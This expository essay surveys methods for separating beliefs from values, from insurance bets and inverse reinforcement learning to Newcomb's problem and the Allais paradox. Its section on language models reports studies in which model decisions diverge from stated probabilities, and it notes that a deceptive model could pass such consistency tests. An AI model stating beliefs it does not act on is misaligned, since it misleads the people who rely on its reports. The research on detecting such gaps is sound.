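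In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) gives an example on which we can try several methods. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean much more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. An insurer offers her a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not.

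Buying the policy would gain her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose her $10,000 if he recovers. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in either case will conclude that she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis. In fact, she thinks paralysis is nine times as likely as recovery, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

### Asking directly

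The simplest method is to ask her how likely he is to recover. This assumes that she knows her own opinion, can put a number on it and will report it honestly. She might say 50% to keep her family's spirits up.

Economists often try to encourage honesty by paying for accuracy. Under one common rule, someone who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they do best on average by reporting what they really believe. But the wife's expected utility from reporting r is

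0.1 × 81 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.9 × 1 × [1 − r²]

which is highest when r = 8.1 / (8.1 + 0.9) = 0.9. Paying her for accuracy therefore gives her a reason to say 90%, the same wrong figure that the insurance suggested. In her case, an unpaid answer may be more reliable than a paid one.

### Imagined probabilities

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. The observer might ask the wife to imagine that her husband's chance of recovery is known to be 50%, and to state the most she would then pay for the same $100,000 policy. If she answers truthfully, she will say about $1,220. Since the two cases are equally likely, only her values explain why she would pay so little. The payout minus her price is $98,780, about 81 times $1,220, so the observer learns that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Combining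 this ratio with her response to the real policy gives her real belief, 10%.

The method assumes that she would value money in the imaginary situation exactly as she does now. She also has to predict her own choice correctly, with nothing at stake. Tsakas considers such hypothetical choices cumbersome to collect. They are also a poor test of whether new facts leave values unchanged, because the method already assumes that values stay the same when the probabilities change.

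### Actions that influence the outcome

Jacques Drèze gave the example of an archer who could miss on purpose to win a bet. By 1961, he had also seen that influence over an event can be useful evidence, because people's efforts to change what happens show which outcome they prefer.

For example, suppose we pay the archer different amounts for hitting and missing, and find that he doesn't care which he does when a hit pays nothing and a miss pays £50, or when a hit pays £100 and a miss pays £250. An extra £100 after a hit is then worth as much to him as an extra £200 after a miss, so money is worth twice as much to him when he hits.

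This makes it possible to interpret his bets. Suppose he is trying to hit the target, and is indifferent between an extra £1 for a hit and an extra £3 for a miss. Since an extra £1 is worth twice as much to him if he hits, the probability p he gives to hitting satisfies 2p = 3(1 − p), so it is 60%. An observer who thought money was worth the same to him either way would wrongly infer 75%.

The calculation assumes that the archer cares only about the result and the money. If he also hates shooting badly on purpose, he will demand more for a miss, and the observer may mistake this for a difference in what money is worth to him. The method also works only for events that the person can still influence. As Tsakas points out, it cannot reveal beliefs about something already settled, such as whether a patient has an allergy. It can't be used with the wife either, since she cannot affect her husband's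 recovery.

### The proxy method

Tsakas's own method measures the wife's belief about her husband's health through her bets about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a trial of a promising drug, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which treatment he got. The husband doesn't know about the trial, so it cannot affect his health through his expectations.

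The observer first offers her bets on which treatment he received. These bets count only if he recovers. Whether she bets on the drug or the placebo, she can win money only if he is well, so the extra value of money in that case cancels out. Suppose her bets show that, if he recovers, she will think it 80% likely that he had the drug, and that a second set of bets, which count only if he stays paralysed, puts that likelihood at 40%.

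Let x be the chance of recovery that she gives him now that he is in the trial. Her two answers have to average to the 50% chance of receiving the drug, so

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

and x is 0.25. This is enough to fill in the whole table of her beliefs.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

She thinks his chance of recovery if he received the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. A placebo does nothing for him, so she would also put his chance at 10% if there were no trial. The observer can then use the insurance policy to work out that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

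The method has four conditions:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received.
- One possible result of the proxy, here the placebo, tells her nothing about his health.
- She accepts the announced odds of 50%.
- Her two answers differ. If both were 50%, any value of x would fit.

Her bets can confirm only the last condition, and only if the first holds. They can sometimes show that one of the others is false. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is absurd to assume that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers, but reasonable to assume that, once he has, she doesn't care which pill he took. If the drug had serious side effects, the observer could choose another proxy. For example, the wife might hear that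 a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing.

Small failures of these conditions can cause large errors. Suppose the wife suspects that the researchers are favouring her husband, and privately puts his chance of getting the drug at 60%. She still thinks his chance of recovery is 40% with the drug and 10% without it. She will then bet as if the chance that he got the drug is 86% if he recovers and 50% if he doesn't. An observer who relies on the announced 50% chance of getting the drug will solve 0.86x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, where x is her probability that he recovers, and conclude that she thinks recovery is impossible. A second proxy would be a useful check, since two proxies are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

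The wife also has to correctly infer her husband's treatment from his health, which many people would find hard. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), suggests correcting for such mistakes with extra data on how people revise their beliefs. It also suggests using proxies to study wishful thinking. A partisan who bets heavily on their own party may be overconfident, or may enjoy money more after a victory.

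Tsakas assumes that new information changes beliefs and leaves values alone, but repeating the measurement would test this. Suppose a scan gives some hope, and a new proxy shows that the wife now puts her husband's chance of recovery at 30%. If a dollar is still worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, the most she will pay for the $100,000 policy should fall from $10,000 to $2,800. If she would still pay up to $10,000, the ratio must have fallen from 81 to 21, which is evidence that her values changed as well as her beliefs. An observer can therefore distinguish the two kinds of change in principle, provided a suitable proxy is available before and after the news.

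### People who are wrong about how their actions work

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out what someone wants from a long series of actions. Their methods infer a reward function, which gives a number to each step the person takes and serves as a utility function. Most of these methods assume that people know what their actions do. If someone confuses a machine's left and right controls, such a method will infer that they want to go the wrong way.

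Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, gave an early demonstration of how to avoid this mistake. Their model gives the probability that a person in situation s takes action a as

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects from taking action a and then carrying on as the model predicts. People are therefore likely to choose actions that seem good to them, though they sometimes choose others. Q depends both on the rewards and on what the person believes each action leads to, so a strange choice could come from either.

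Reddy and colleagues separate beliefs from values by starting with tasks whose goals are known. They find the beliefs that best explain a person's actions in those tasks, then use those beliefs to infer the rewards in a task whose goal is unknown. A single known task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. With several different goals, the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

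Researchers tested methods for inferring rewards on a simulated person who moved around a grid with badly mistaken beliefs about how to move. The standard method, which assumed the person's beliefs were correct, failed to learn the rewards. A new method first learned the beliefs and then recovered the rewards accurately. A third method, which tried to learn both at once, did better than guessing but much worse than the new one.

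Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and a model of a game slower than the real one best explained their actions. When a computer used this model to work out where players were trying to go and helped them get there, they crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

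The study of real players is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody knew what the players believed about the game, and the researchers tested whether the model helped them play without trying to infer unknown values. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may understand how something works and still plan as if it were simpler, because planning around how it really works is too hard.

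### Where economics and machine learning stand

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently developed nearly the same mathematics, including the formula above. Both fields also face the same shortage of evidence. Suppose a person can be in any of ten situations and has two possible actions in each. A complete record of their behaviour gives ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. By Rawat and Rust's count, the model has 211 unknowns: ten for rewards, 200 for beliefs about where each action leads, and one for how much the person discounts the future.

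Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then measure the probabilities from data and, with some further restrictions, solve for the rewards. But this assumption rules out mistaken beliefs, so the model treats a choice based on a mistake as evidence about values. Rawat and Rust warn that many newer machine learning methods, which never estimate beliefs explicitly, make the same assumption without stating it.

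Researchers can also study a case where the rewards are obvious. A professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so Axel Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. They could then estimate what servers believe about the effects of serving in different directions, and argued that some poor choices come from distorted beliefs. This approach resembles the first step of Reddy's method, and it works only when the observer already knows what people want.

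The observer can also watch the same person in two environments. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the person's rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. The proof assumes that the person's values are the same in both, so this method can help identify fixed values but cannot show that they are fixed.

Choosing the wrong reward function may do no harm until the facts change. Computer scientists have shown that certain changes to the rewards, known as potential-based shaping, do not affect behaviour in a given environment. For the person who gets into the car to buy chocolate, an observer could add a reward of 0.5 for going out to the car and subtract 0.5 for getting out of it at the end. Ignoring discounting, the total for every trip stays the same, so the original and altered rewards fit all the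 person's past behaviour equally well. If someone then steals the car, the person orders a pizza under the original rewards, but under the altered ones could keep collecting 0.5 for each walk out to an empty parking space. The observer has mistaken an instrumental value for a terminal one, and could not have discovered this from the person's behaviour before the theft.

All these methods also rely on a model of how people turn beliefs and values into actions, and the model is never quite right. Many of the methods assume, for instance, that people don't mind risk, when most people do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and a better model reduced them. They cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring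 the simplest explanation does not solve the problem if the observer has to learn both the rewards and the model of behaviour. Rawat and Rust report little work so far on how to tell whether people choose badly because they cannot find the best option or because they have irrational beliefs.

### Whether language models act on their stated beliefs

Since the start of 2026, researchers have run several experiments of this kind on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Asking people for a probability may influence what they choose afterwards. Researchers can avoid this with a language model by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so neither answer can affect the other.

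*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this design for four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and the causes of crying in infants. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and one to reason very little. They ran the 200 cases in each task five times. The models estimated the probability that a patient had the condition and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

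If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a patient's condition, also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the other 80, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models.

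A second test checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards the decisions that are better for ill patients. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the evidence was weaker, and Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed the test.

Yamin and colleagues assume that the value of a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, an observer could explain any pattern of decisions by supposing that the model cared more about some patients than others, as the second doctor cared more about patients without an allergy. They also prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour could come from a nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, since a clever enough deceiver could also pass.

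In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the most capable models. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 questions. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

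The researchers tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For capable models, a number inferred from the three probability answers predicted the decisions well, and a number inferred from the decisions also predicted the probability answers. These predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

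The two results are compatible because a stated probability can predict most decisions and still omit some information. Smolin and Wilder also found that the decisions of capable models usually contained little extra information about the truth. Both studies found that weaker models' statements were less reliable guides to their decisions. The studies are not fully independent, since Bryan Wilder is an author of both.

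Another of Smolin and Wilder's findings suggests a problem with using separate conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning between attempts. Separate conversations keep the two answers from influencing each other, but a model that states 30% in one may be acting on 40% in the other. This could explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found.

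### Whether a stable utility function fits their choices

Smolin and Wilder told the models what payoffs to use in most of the decisions, the reverse of Karni and Schmeidler's method, which stipulates the probabilities. They described the same payoffs as an instruction to act if the probability is above 33%, a statement that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. These descriptions are equivalent for a model that maximises expected points. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following all three. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet, so the values that fit their choices depended on the wording.

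In a second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the models no payoffs in their basic test and tried to infer them. They used the same four models and medical tasks as before. They treated each model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and found the relative costs of a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each model made the best decision according to these costs.

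| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models were much worse at describing their values than at stating their beliefs. A fixed set of penalties inferred from their decisions explained most of what they did. This result is less impressive than it looks because the models deferred almost every time in some tasks, and any set with a low penalty for deferring would predict that.

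Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small maze in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The data covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity rather than its statements, and inferred the value it placed on each situation from its moves. They then measured how much value it lost by not taking the best move according to those beliefs and values. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

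The estimated beliefs about the maze became less precise after reasoning, so Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model had become better at acting on its beliefs without forming more precise ones. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also inferred the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the loss may come from the change in those values. And information that researchers can find in a model's internal activity may not affect its decision.

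The second study by Yamin and colleagues comes closest to testing whether new facts change choices while values stay fixed. They gave the models accurate probabilities for each patient and predicted how much this would reduce the harm from wrong decisions if the inferred costs stayed the same. The predictions failed, with a slightly negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When they re-inferred the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, though some rise was likely, since the new costs came from the same decisions they were predicting. The models now acted as if deferring had become more costly relative to making a mistake.

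The models' inferred costs also changed when the researchers gave them only the probabilities they had stated themselves, which told them nothing new about the patient. So this may not be a change in values caused by information, although it looks like one. Seeing a number may have made the risk of error more salient, much as a reminder might make a car buyer think about fuel. Or the models may have been acting on different probabilities from the ones they stated in a separate conversation, in which case the inferred costs were already wrong. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by letting a model reason about a patient once, then copying that reasoning into several new conversations and asking for a probability in some and a decision in others.

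## Whether values and beliefs settle the choice without a further rule

Even an observer who knew exactly what a person values and believes would need a rule for combining the two to work out what the person should choose. One candidate is the formula EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). But philosophers disagree about how to read P(o | a), and some think that adding up probability times utility is only one of several reasonable ways to combine beliefs and values.

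### Two readings of "given the action"

A student argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have more fun if she doesn't study. Her mistake is ignoring that studying makes her more likely to pass, which is why the formula uses the probability of each outcome given the action. But one event can make another "more likely" either by helping to cause it or only by being evidence for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to be heads too, because the first toss is evidence about the bias, although it has no effect on the second. Evidential decision theory counts everything that an action is evidence for, while causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about.

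The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle in 1960 to which the theories give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor studied you and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. It is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. You know all this, and you want only as much money as possible.

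Let p be your probability that the million is already in the box, and let utility be proportional to dollars.

| | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |

On the evidential reading, taking one box is better by $979,000. On the causal reading, taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, because nothing you do now can change what is in the box. Both readings use the same values and information. The predictor's accuracy hardly affects the conflict, since the evidential theory recommends one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and the causal theory recommends both even if the predictor is never wrong.

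The best argument for taking one box is the record of earlier players. According to Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, those who took one box almost always left with a million dollars, and most of those who took both left with a thousand. If the only aim is money, it seems perverse to follow a theory whose followers reliably end up poor. Causal theorists reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class didn't make them rich. The players who left with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000 instead.

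The best argument for taking both boxes involves a friend who can see inside the opaque one and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both whether it is empty or holds a million. It seems odd for a theory of rational choice to imply the opposite of what you know a fully informed adviser would say. The evidential theory also implies that you should pay to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor threatens to open the opaque box in front of you unless you hand over $100,000. Once you see inside, you will take both boxes whatever is there, so refusing to pay is strong evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who refuse, paying is worth $890,000 and refusing only $11,000.

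According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor next week has a good causal reason to become the sort of person who takes one box. That disposition will cause the predictor to put the million in. But causal theorists still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Critics think a theory is refuted if following it means becoming disposed to act against it. The dispute is more than 50 years old, and philosophers are no closer to agreeing.

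Puzzles of the same form can arise without a predictor. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose a man believes this, and gives utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both, and −10 to cancer without smoking. If he thinks cancer is 80% likely given that he smokes and 20% likely given that he doesn't, smoking has an evidential expected utility of −7 and not smoking has −2. Under the evidential theory, he should stop. Under the causal theory, he should carry on, because smoking gives him one extra unit of utility whether or not he has the gene. A defender of the evidential theory can answer that he already feels the desire to smoke. If the gene influences his choice only through that desire, then the desire is already evidence that he has the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds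 no more. This reply works in some medical cases but not in Newcomb's problem, where the choice itself remains good evidence of the prediction.

Causal theorists have also rewritten the formula. In David Lewis's version,

EU(a) = Σ P(k) × U(a and k)

where each k is a complete hypothesis about how the things the person cares about depend on what they do now. The probabilities P(k) are the same for every action, so an action gets no credit for being a good sign. We can't choose between the formulas by appealing to the representation theorems, because James Joyce proved one that yields either theory, depending on how we interpret its probabilities.

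The choice of formula makes no difference to most decisions. A doctor who knows why she is prescribing penicillin learns nothing about the patient's allergy from her own decision to prescribe it, so both formulas give prescribing it an expected utility of 0.86. The formulas can recommend different actions only when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. A person who always uses the same formula is still following a fixed rule, but their values and information do not determine which formula to use.

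### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais attacked another part of the formula, the adding up. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* gives a version of his example that asks people to make two hypothetical choices, between A and B and between C and D. We can set out the options as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
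| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people choose A over B because A makes them millionaires for certain. They choose D over C because the chances of winning are nearly the same, 10% and 11%, and D's prize is much bigger.

No utility function over money allows both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and chooses A over B must have

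u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Choosing D over C requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

This is the opposite of the result for A and B. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, then $1 million would need a utility both above and below 10/11. The proof assumes nothing about the utilities, so the contradiction remains even if each extra million matters less than the last.

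The trouble comes from the last column of the table, which is the only place where the choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D. One of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any column in which both options give the same prize. A simple argument for it is that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, the choice will have made no difference, and if one of the first 11 comes up, A offers the same prize as C, and B the same as D.

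Allais thought that the column matters, because the 1% chance of getting nothing is the only such chance in B but adds to an 89% chance of getting nothing in C and D. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, lists three ways to respond to his example. We can reject expected utility theory, call the popular choices irrational, or describe the options differently. That most people choose A and D does not show which response is right. Ahmed's review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out that a theory of how people should choose may not need to match how they actually choose. But Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, stress that Allais meant his example as an argument about what is reasonable. Anyone who still prefers A and D after seeing the proof has to decide whether to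 trust the principle or that preference.

### Attitude to risk as a third component

Buchak trusts the preference for a sure gain. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 for certain than a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat Bob like Alice, as if extra dollars mattered less to him the more he had.

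The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this way of explaining caution has absurd consequences. Suppose someone would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility and extra money never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would do that, so people who turn down small bets are probably not all like Alice.

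Buchak concludes that a person making a decision has to settle three things: how much they value each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far they will risk a worse outcome for the chance of a better one. She represents the third by a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

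where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. For gambles with more outcomes, we start from the worst and add each improvement in turn, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

This is enough to fit Allais's choices. Suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2.

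| | Expected utility | Value when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The cautious person values B at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, because B gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The 1% chance of getting nothing lowers B's value by nearly 2%, which makes A the better choice. D still beats C. A risk function fits these choices only if the weight drops more from certainty to 99% than from 11% to 10%.

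Buchak's proposal contradicts the claim that values and beliefs determine preferences over actions. For the buyer of the flat that may be damp, in the fast market and with a 70% chance that the flat was sound, buying at once scored 0.40 and waiting for the survey 0.28. For a second buyer with the same utilities and probabilities but the risk function r(p) = p², buying at once is worth −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02 and waiting is worth 0.28² = 0.08. The second buyer should therefore wait, and the first should buy at once, even though they want and believe the same things.

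New facts can still change the wise choice while the utilities and the risk function both stay fixed. If the cautious buyer becomes 95% sure that the flat is sound, buying at once is worth 0.81 and waiting only 0.14, so the buyer should now buy at once. The choice between the two drugs doesn't depend on attitude to risk. Recovery and death are the only outcomes, so the drug with the higher chance of recovery has the higher value under any risk function that always gives more weight to a higher probability.

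The central disagreement is over whether rationality permits different risk functions. Defenders of expected utility can argue that averages are the right guide because following them does best in the long run, and that a risk-weighter may make a plan and then have reason to abandon it. The long-run argument is convincing for someone who will face many small bets, but much less so for someone who will be offered a certain million once. Rejecting expected utility also doesn't settle what should replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival theory by Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in which a person's attitude to risk can change with the utilities at stake. Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) develops more general versions of Buchak's theory.

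### Unknown probabilities

Many people have preferences about Daniel Ellsberg's urn that no set of probabilities can fit, just as no set of utilities can fit common preferences about Allais's lottery. In the version in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win £1,000 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is green, which implies that they think red more likely than green. But they would also rather win it if the ball is green or blue than if it is red or blue, which implies that they think green more likely than red.

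Buchak's risk function does not help here, because it starts from a single probability for each event. People seem to like knowing the odds, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "green or blue". One rule that fits this preference is to judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning across all possible mixtures of balls. Red then scores 1/3 and green scores 0, while "green or blue" scores 2/3 and "red or blue" scores 1/3. This rule is very cautious, because it ignores how well a bet might do with other mixtures. Schwarz suggests a gentler explanation, that preferring known odds saves effort because it is hard to work out how far the evidence supports an unknown proportion.

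### Describing the outcomes more finely

Defenders of expected utility can keep their formula and change the list of outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, which is worse than just getting nothing. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the terms in the proof no longer match, and the contradiction disappears.

The new outcome, getting nothing after turning down a certain million, may have to be very bad for A to beat B. If nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2, the new outcome needs a utility below −9. The regret would have to matter more than nine times as much as the difference between a million and nothing. If $5 million is worth only 1.2, a utility just below −1 is enough. We could ask people whether they would feel that bad.

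Savage thought that describing outcomes carefully was part of using the theory. In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu discuss his example of someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic without knowing whether it will be near water or a tennis court. Owning the racket can't count as an outcome, because its value depends on where the picnic is. Savage says that the outcomes are things like enjoying a swim with friends, or sitting in the sun with a useless new racket while they swim. This redescription isn't suspicious, because anyone would have agreed to it before the choice.

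But redescription causes trouble elsewhere in Savage's theory. To measure an outcome's utility, Savage assumes that some act produces it in every state. The shopper would therefore have to rank an act that gives her a refreshing swim even when there is no water for miles. In another of Savage's examples, a man has to finish making an omelette. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. Gaifman and Liu point out that he would have to consider getting a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Similarly, "nothing, after turning down a certain million" would have to be available to someone who was never offered a certain million. The more an outcome's description includes about how it came about, the fewer states it could occur in.

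This is a serious objection to Savage's method of measuring utilities, but there are ways round it. Gaifman and Liu show that two outcomes available in every state are enough if the decision involves only finitely many events, acts and outcomes. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to rank impossible combinations, such as a swim without water.

Baccelli and Mongin raise a problem specific to regret. If we add regret to one cell of the table, we should add it wherever people would feel it. Someone who takes the certain million will regret missing $5 million if ticket 7 is drawn, and someone who chooses D will regret missing the other option's million if ticket 1 is drawn. Once we fill in every cell by comparing the two options ticket by ticket, the regrets in the choice between A and B are the same as those in the choice between C and D, so regret of this kind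 can't explain why people choose differently in the two cases. Disappointment can, because it depends on how a prize compares with what other tickets would have paid under the same option. But a theory of disappointment violates the sure-thing principle, which the redescription was meant to save.

A defender can answer that people are hurt by having thrown away a certainty, not just by having picked the option that turned out worse. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have formalised this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, so the value of winning nothing can depend on whether another choice would have guaranteed a prize. In their theory, people who choose A and D are maximising desirability. This makes the redescription defensible, but only for people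 who care about the certainty they gave up. It misdescribes Bob if he would feel no worse about losing after giving up a certainty and instead gives more weight to the worst that could happen.

### The charge of emptiness

If we can always split outcomes more finely until a choice fits the theory, the theory permits any choice. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such a split "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without limits on redescription, we can't use the theory to predict what people will do or to work out what they should do.

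Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the danger with an investor who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. No utility function can represent these circular preferences. But if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which removes the circle. Redescribing the outcomes in this way works on any circle of preferences and on any other behaviour, as it did with the businessman who survived the plane crash.

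John Broome's traveller also has circular preferences, but his are harder to dismiss. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have climbed would be cowardly. Treating "home" and "home, having shirked the mountains" as different options seems to capture fairly what he cares about.

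Broome's solution is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires the person to be indifferent between them. Cowardice is a good reason to think less of a day at home, so the traveller may count two kinds of day. Which shares the investor rejected doesn't affect the return on Fiat, so he may not count two kinds of Fiat share, and his preferences are irrational. In the Allais case, choosing A and D can be consistent with expected utility if it is reasonable to mind having turned down a certain million. Otherwise, the choices are a mistake.

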